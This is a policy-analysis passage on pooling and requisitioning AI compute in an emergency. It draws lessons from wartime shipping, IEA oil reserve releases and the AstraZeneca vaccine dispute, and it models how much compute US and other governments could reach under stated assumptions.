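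The Senate Committee on Commerce's *Energy Transportation Security Act of 1974* (1974) called American control of these ships "illusory rather than actual", partly because their crews owed the United States no allegiance. The Defense Department estimated that it would need 12.6 million tons of tanker capacity in a major emergency, but American-flag tankers had only 7.8 million. The committee was backing a bill to make importers use more American tankers, so it had a reason to stress these doubts. President Ford vetoed the bill.

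Kramer (2008) reports in *The Use of Foreign-Flagged or Foreign-Owned Shipping in U.S. Military Sealift* that many of the ships the government could requisition were dry-bulk carriers, which are of little use for moving an army. Chains of holding companies could also make it hard to tell who really owned a ship.

There seems to be no public record of the United States requisitioning a ship under this doctrine since the Second World War. When it needed more ships for the Gulf War, it mostly rented them, and foreign-flag ships carried about 27% of the cargo between August 1990 and March 1991. Kramer concludes that the risks of using foreign ships proved moderate in both wars against Iraq.

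The government also had its own reserve fleet, whose ships were meant to be ready in 5 to 20 days. Many of the 74 ships were late in 1990, largely because nobody had maintained their engines properly. Few working sailors knew how to run the old steam engines, so officials called people out of retirement, including a man of 92. Reserved chips could cause similar trouble if nobody had run the government's model on them before the crisis.

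Unlike the Dublin data center, a ship may sail into an American port, where the government can seize it, so in one way a ship is easier to reach.

The government still tracks the fleet. The Maritime Administration's *Request for Comments on the Renewal of a Previously Approved Information Collection* (2026) says that about 60 American owners report their foreign-registered ships each year, giving each ship's type, capacity, speed, country of registration and ultimate owner. The reports take each company about an hour and cost the government less than $5,000 a year in total. A similar list of American-owned AI chips abroad would cost more, because chips change customers more often than ships change owners, but it would still be cheap compared with the chips themselves.

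### Oil reserves

Western governments created the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974, after Arab countries cut off oil exports to the United States and some of its allies. Members that import more oil than they export must hold reserves equal to at least 90 days of net imports. IEA members have released oil together six times, including twice in 2022.

| Crisis | Decision | Amount |
|---|---|---|
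| Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, August 2, 1990 | Plan agreed on January 11, 1991, and activated on January 17 | 2.5 million barrels a day, including about 2 million from stocks |
| Russia's invasion of Ukraine, February 24, 2022 | March 1 and April 1, 2022 | About 183 million barrels in total |
| War in the Middle East, February 28, 2026 | March 11, 2026 | 400 million barrels, with later pledges of 426 million |

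In 1990 the IEA's members waited more than five months to act after Iraq invaded Kuwait, mainly because other producers had made up for most of the lost oil. Once they had a plan, they activated it on the day the US-led bombing began. Oil prices fell sharply that day, and the United States sold only about half of the 34 million barrels it had offered.

The 2026 release was much larger. Governments met on March 10 and agreed on the total the next day, according to the IEA (2026). *IEA to release emergency oil reserves to stabilise global prices* (News On AIR, March 16, 2026) reported that members in Asia and Oceania would start releasing oil immediately, and those in Europe and the Americas at the end of March.

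They could decide this quickly because they already knew how much oil they had. Members held more than 1.2 billion barrels in emergency stocks, and companies held another 600 million because governments required them to. Each government already had the power to release the oil in its own country. At the meeting, members therefore mainly had to agree on how much to release, without having to establish who owned the oil, whether it existed or who would compensate the owners.

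The members left some details until later. When the IEA (2026) published each country's contribution, it still had no breakdown for several countries, including Finland and France. The United States had pledged 172 million barrels and Japan nearly 80 million, together about three-fifths of the total, while Ireland had pledged 1.7 million. Canada, a net exporter with no duty to hold stocks, promised extra production instead.

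About 119 million barrels were to come from the stocks that companies had to hold. To release these, a government lowers the requirement and lets the companies sell the difference. Governments could similarly require each large cloud company to rent out 5% of its chips on contracts that the company can interrupt, and then decide in a crisis how many of those contracts to interrupt. At the Dublin site, 5% would be 500 chips.

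Countries can also keep part of their oil reserve abroad, as Ireland does. EU law forbids a member state to obstruct the release of emergency oil that it stores for another. An American planner would want something close to this from Ireland for the chips in Dublin, but the oil arrangement works because the owner has paid for the oil in advance and the host government has already given up its right to interfere.

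The main weakness of the 2026 release was that it was too small. About 20 million barrels a day had passed through the Strait of Hormuz in 2025, so 400 million barrels would replace only 20 days of normal traffic. Bloomberg's *IEA to Release Record 400 Million Barrels From Oil Reserves* (2026) noted that the release was far larger than the one in 2022, but that the supply losses might be much larger too. The oil also took time to move. According to Fuel Oil News' *IEA Countries to Release Oil Amid Middle East Conflict* (2026), the United States expected to need about 120 days to deliver its share, which works out to 1.4 million barrels a day. The IEA said that reopening the strait to regular shipping mattered more than the release.

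### The AstraZeneca dispute

In August 2020 the European Commission ordered 300 million doses of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, which EU countries were to divide by population. Britain had its own contract with the company, which planned to make the vaccine in both Britain and the EU. On January 22, 2021, AstraZeneca told the EU that the first deliveries to it would be much smaller than planned because a plant in Belgium was producing less than expected.

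The EU asked for doses made in Britain, pointing out that its contract with AstraZeneca listed British factories among the production sites. AstraZeneca replied that Britain had priority for what those factories made, and that the company had promised the EU only its "best reasonable efforts". Both buyers believed they had a right to the same vaccine, and no one had the authority to divide it.

Eight days after AstraZeneca's warning, the EU began requiring companies to get permission before exporting COVID-19 vaccines. The original plan would also have restricted vaccines crossing from Ireland into Northern Ireland, but the Commission dropped that part within hours, after objections from Dublin and London. In early March, Italy used the new rules to stop about 250,000 doses from going to Australia.

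The EU rarely refused permission, though. Its factories exported about 77 million vaccine doses between the start of December and late March, including 21 million to Britain. A broad export ban could have hurt the EU too, because a British factory made ingredients for the Pfizer vaccine produced in the EU. Canada and 3M had made a similar argument against American limits on mask exports in 2020.

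As a form of denial, the controls could keep vaccine in the EU but could not make AstraZeneca produce more. By the end of March the company had delivered about 30 million of the 120 million doses the EU expected by then. The Commission sued in April, and in June a Belgian court ordered the company to deliver another 50 million doses by late September. The two sides reached a settlement on September 3, more than seven months after the first warning.

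A cloud company could cause the same kind of dispute by promising the same 2,000 chips in Dublin to both the Irish and American governments. Each government would count all 2,000 in its emergency plan, and neither would learn of the promise to the other until both asked for the chips.

### What would work for compute

Compute is more like merchant shipping than oil, because the time a ship or chip sits idle can't be recovered later. A compute reserve would therefore consist mostly of chips rented to customers who had agreed to give them up in a crisis.

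Pooling compute would not require shipping anything. An operator can reassign chips in minutes if it has the authority and the model is ready, so almost all the delay would come from deciding. Suppose three governments need 10,000 chips for a 30-day emergency. If they took 11 days to agree, as the IEA's members did in 2026, they would lose 2.6 million of the 7.2 million chip-hours they wanted. If they took 13 months, as the Allies did with ships, the emergency would end before they reassigned any chips.

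Selling the reserve on the open market, as governments do with oil, would not work as well. Oil released in Japan can lower prices in Ireland, whoever buys it. If governments released chips to the highest bidder, a company training a chatbot might outbid the hospitals, and the attackers might rent some of the chips. Governments would need to choose which computing jobs to run, as the Allied committees chose which cargoes to ship.

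Commitments made in advance would help only if they were specific. The Allies' guarantee to Belgium named no one to provide the ships, and AstraZeneca had promised only to try. A promise of compute should at least name the operator that must free the chips. The governments should also test it at least once a year by running a real job on the chips, so that they find any neglected equipment before a crisis.

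They would also need a shared list of their capacity. For each site, it could give the number and type of chips, the owner, the operator, how much notice customers must get, and every government with a claim to the machines. The last item would reveal when the same capacity had been promised twice, as in Dublin. Operators may not want to share this information with foreign governments, and the list would help an attacker choose what to bomb. Governments could reduce both problems by sharing only totals for each country and notice period, while an official in each country kept the details.

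Someone must also have the authority to decide how pooled compute is used, but this doesn't require an international body with power over every country's machines. In 1917 the Allies rejected a body with that kind of power over their ships. They still managed to divide their shipping because the members of the Allied Maritime Transport Council were ministers who could give orders at home. The officials who did the Council's daily work also had authority or influence in their own ministries and learned to trust one another. For compute, each government could appoint an official who can approve a job and call the operators, with a deputy for nights and weekends.

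It helped the Allies that each Council member already controlled its own merchant ships by the time the Council met, and that British officials were tracking the movements of every ocean-going ship in the world. No government today seems to have comparable control over the AI chips on its territory, or even a complete public count of them.

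## An estimate of how much compute an order reaches

A US emergency order would get most of its compute from data centers in the United States. This estimate relies partly on guesses because there is no complete count of the chips, but the guesses would have to be very wrong to change this main result.

### Multiplying the chances

For each group of similar sites, reachable compute is the capacity multiplied by four chances: that the order binds the operator (*a*), that the operator can carry it out (*c*), that the host government allows it (*h*) and that the site still works (*s*). If the operator can free only part of a site, *c* is lower. A planner would add up the results for all the groups.

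The chance of each step has to be estimated assuming that the earlier steps succeeded, or the result can be far off. Suppose there are ten equal sites abroad. The operator can redirect five of them from Seattle, local staff control the other five, and five of the ten host governments would allow an American order. The governments that insisted on local control are probably the ones that would refuse. If so, the order would reach all five sites that the operator can redirect, whereas multiplying 50% by 50% gives only two and a half.

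Multiplying can also produce an overestimate. In a war, the hosts most willing to help the United States might be those under attack, and their data centers might be the ones without power. If five hosts agreed but all five of their sites were down, the order would reach no compute, but the multiplication would still give two and a half sites.

### What American companies run

This estimate divides the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 into 100 units of about 200,000 H100-equivalents each. Epoch AI's list of clusters puts about 75 units in the United States and 15 in China, which leaves 10 elsewhere. The estimate assumes that American companies run all 75 US units. Foreign companies actually run a few of those sites, but a rated order would apply to them too.

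American companies operate 56% of the AI investment that Richardson and colleagues found outside the United States. If they run the same share of the 25 units of compute outside the country, they have 14 units abroad. If they run none of China's 15 units and half of the remaining 10, they have 5. Compute abroad is therefore between 6% (5 out of 80) and 16% (14 out of 89) of what American companies run.

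The higher figure, 14 units, is high but possible. Epoch's customs data puts 18 units in third countries. If American companies ran three-quarters of those, which is their share of the investment with a known operator, they would have 13.5 units there. The figure looks impossible only if 10 units are outside the United States and China, because American companies would then have to run at least 4 units in China.

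These sums are rough because they mix datasets from different dates and use investment as a proxy for computing capacity. They also depend on who counts as an operator. American companies had some role, such as supplying hardware or money, in 93% of the AI investment that Richardson and colleagues found. Counting all of that investment would give 23 units abroad, but a company that only sold the chips can't run a job on them.

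Company accounts offer a rough check. Amazon's *SEGMENT INFORMATION*, from its 2025 annual report, lists $321.9 billion of property, equipment and operating leases in the United States and $121.2 billion elsewhere, so about 27% by value is abroad. That includes warehouses and ordinary servers, which may be more spread out than AI chips. Still, the figure gives reason to doubt that as little as 6% of Amazon's AI compute is abroad.

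The shares are also changing. The United States acquired 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a news report on Epoch's customs data. Europe 2031 forecasts an American share of a little under 70% by 2031. Neither change would put most American-run compute abroad.

### What a US order would reach

Suppose the US government orders its companies to free as much compute as they can for the cyber crisis, without prior agreement with other governments. The percentages below are assumptions based on the legal and technical evidence, and nobody has measured them.

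| Assumption | One day | One month | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, in the United States | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| *a*, abroad | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| *c*, everywhere | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| *h*, abroad: low, middle, high | 50%, 70%, 90% | 20%, 50%, 80% | 30%, 60%, 90% |
| *s*, everywhere | 95% | 95% | 95% |

At home, *a* is below 100% mainly because companies might keep compute that they don't sell. Abroad, *a* is low because the Defense Production Act probably doesn't apply there, but it rises over a year because Congress could change the law. The operator can free more chips in a month than in a day because it has more time to move its customers.

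Host consent falls after the first day and then partly recovers. On the first day, the host may not have noticed the order or had time to stop it. Within a month, a court or minister could step in. Over a year, the two governments could reach an agreement. At home, *h* is 100% because the United States is the host.

In the United States, the order would reach about 29 units in a day, 46 in a month and 51 in a year. The one-month figure, for example, is 75 × 80% × 80% × 100% × 95%. It reaches much less abroad:

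| Deadline | Host consent | Units reached if US companies run 14 abroad | Units reached if they run 5 abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | Low, middle, high | 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 |
| One month | Low, middle, high | 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |
| One year | Low, middle, high | 1.1, 2.2, 3.2 | 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 |

With 14 units abroad and middling host consent, foreign sites would make up 16% of the compute American companies run but only about 1% of the compute the order reached within a month. That 1% is half a unit, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would still be useful. It is ten times the compute of the Dublin data center if each chip there equals one H100.

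Half a unit is an average, and the government would be unlikely to get that amount. Whether the Act applies abroad is largely a single legal question, and the answer would affect most of the sites at once. The order would reach about 5 units abroad in a month if the Act applies, and none if it doesn't, unless the companies cooperated voluntarily. An emergency planner would therefore do better to count on none than on half a unit.

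The one-year figures are shares of a total that will have grown. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a unit of 200,000 H100-equivalents would grow to 520,000 in a year.

### What changes the result most

The next table varies one assumption at a time for the one-month case with 14 units abroad, keeping the others at their middle values. The ranges are also assumptions.

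| Assumption changed | Range | Units reached abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Operator is bound, or cooperates anyway | 5% to 100% | 0.3 to 5.3 |
| Host allows it | 20% to 80% | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| Compute that US companies run abroad | 5 to 14 units | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Operator can carry out the order | 50% to 95% | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Site works | 70% to 99% | 0.4 to 0.6 |

The result depends most on whether the operator is bound or willing. This factor starts at only 10%, so raising it to 100% would multiply the result by ten, while making every site perfectly reliable would add only about 5%. Different ranges would change these numbers.

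If all the operators cooperated, host consent would become the biggest uncertainty. The order would then reach about 2 units abroad with low consent and 8.5 with high consent. This is the case in which it would matter most whether American officials had contacted host governments, such as the Irish or Finnish government, beforehand.

The total, however, depends more on how much compute operators can free at home. If American operators could free 90% of their compute in a month instead of 80%, the government would gain 5.7 units, more than it would get from all the foreign sites if operators cooperated fully and hosts gave middling consent. A government with limited time to prepare might therefore start by testing how quickly cloud companies can free chips in domestic data centers, such as those in Virginia.

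### What an agreement with hosts would add

Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would probably have to negotiate with the host countries over its claims to foreign sites. What it gained would depend on what the hosts promised.

A host could promise not to interfere. This would raise *h* to, say, 90% rather than 100%, because the host might still break its promise in a crisis. But it wouldn't make the American order binding on the operator. A host could instead promise to use its own emergency powers to order the operator to run the American job. If the host's law were as clear as American law is in the United States, *a* would rise to 80%. Many hosts would have to change their laws to do this.

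| Units reached abroad, out of 14 | One day | One month | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement, middling host consent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Host promises not to interfere | 0.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Host promises to give the order | 4.8 | 7.7 | 8.6 |

Over a month, the host's promise not to interfere adds less than half a unit, while its promise to give the order adds about 7 units. If American companies run only 5 units abroad, the promise to give the order adds about 2.5. A contract with the operator could largely replace the host's order, as long as the host also promised not to interfere.

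Another advantage of an order from the host is that it applies no matter who runs the site. If American companies run only half of the 10 units in third countries, hosts could use their own laws to reach the other half too, including sites in India or South Korea with no American operator. On the same assumptions, an agreement with all of these hosts would reach about 5.5 of the 10 units in a month. The hosts would presumably want something in return, and would also want to keep some of the chips for themselves.

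### A country with mostly foreign operators

Suppose a European country has 100,000 AI chips on its territory, with domestic companies running 20,000 and American companies running 80,000. The 20% domestic share is close to the share in the investment data.

The government is the host, so it doesn't need anyone else's consent to use the sites. Its emergency law only arguably covers computing time, so assume *a* is 70%. Assume also that, over a month, domestic operators can free 80% of their chips, but the American companies' local staff can free only 40% without help from headquarters in Seattle. If 95% of the sites work, the government reaches about 11,000 chips at domestic companies and 21,000 at American ones, or 32,000 in total.

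The most useful agreement for this government would be with the United States. If Washington promised not to stop the companies' headquarters from helping, and the American companies could then also free 80% of their chips, the total would rise to about 53,000. Clearer emergency legislation would also help. If it raised *a* from 70% to 90% without such an agreement, the total would be about 41,000.

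Borrowing compute in the United States could help even more. Europe has about 5 of the world's 100 units. If every European country were in this position, together they could reach about 1.6 units on their own territory. The United States could lend them 2.3 units, which is 5% of the compute it could reach at home in a month. The United States would then be the host, and the Europeans would need its consent.

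### A government that only rents abroad

According to ITPro, South Africa is the only African country where the Oxford census found AI compute from the large public clouds. Suppose the Kenyan government rents 1,000 chips in Virginia and wants to keep using them during the crisis. It cannot give the operator an order, so here *a* is the chance that its contract obliges the operator to keep providing the chips. Assume this is 95%. The chips are already running Kenya's work and no other users have to move off them, so *c* can also be 95%.

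The danger is that the US government takes the chips. American law would then protect the cloud company from a claim for damages, however good Kenya's contract was. If there is a 50% chance that the US government leaves the chips alone for the month, and a 95% chance that the site works, Kenya would keep about 430 chips on average. In practice it would probably keep nearly all of them or almost none.

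If Washington agreed in advance not to displace Kenya's work, *h* could rise to 90% and the average to about 770 chips. Washington would give up very little, since 1,000 chips are a tiny fraction of the compute it could reach at home. But the agreement would protect only the chips Kenya already rents. If Kenya needed another 5,000, it would have to find an operator with free capacity or persuade the US government to let it place a rated order.
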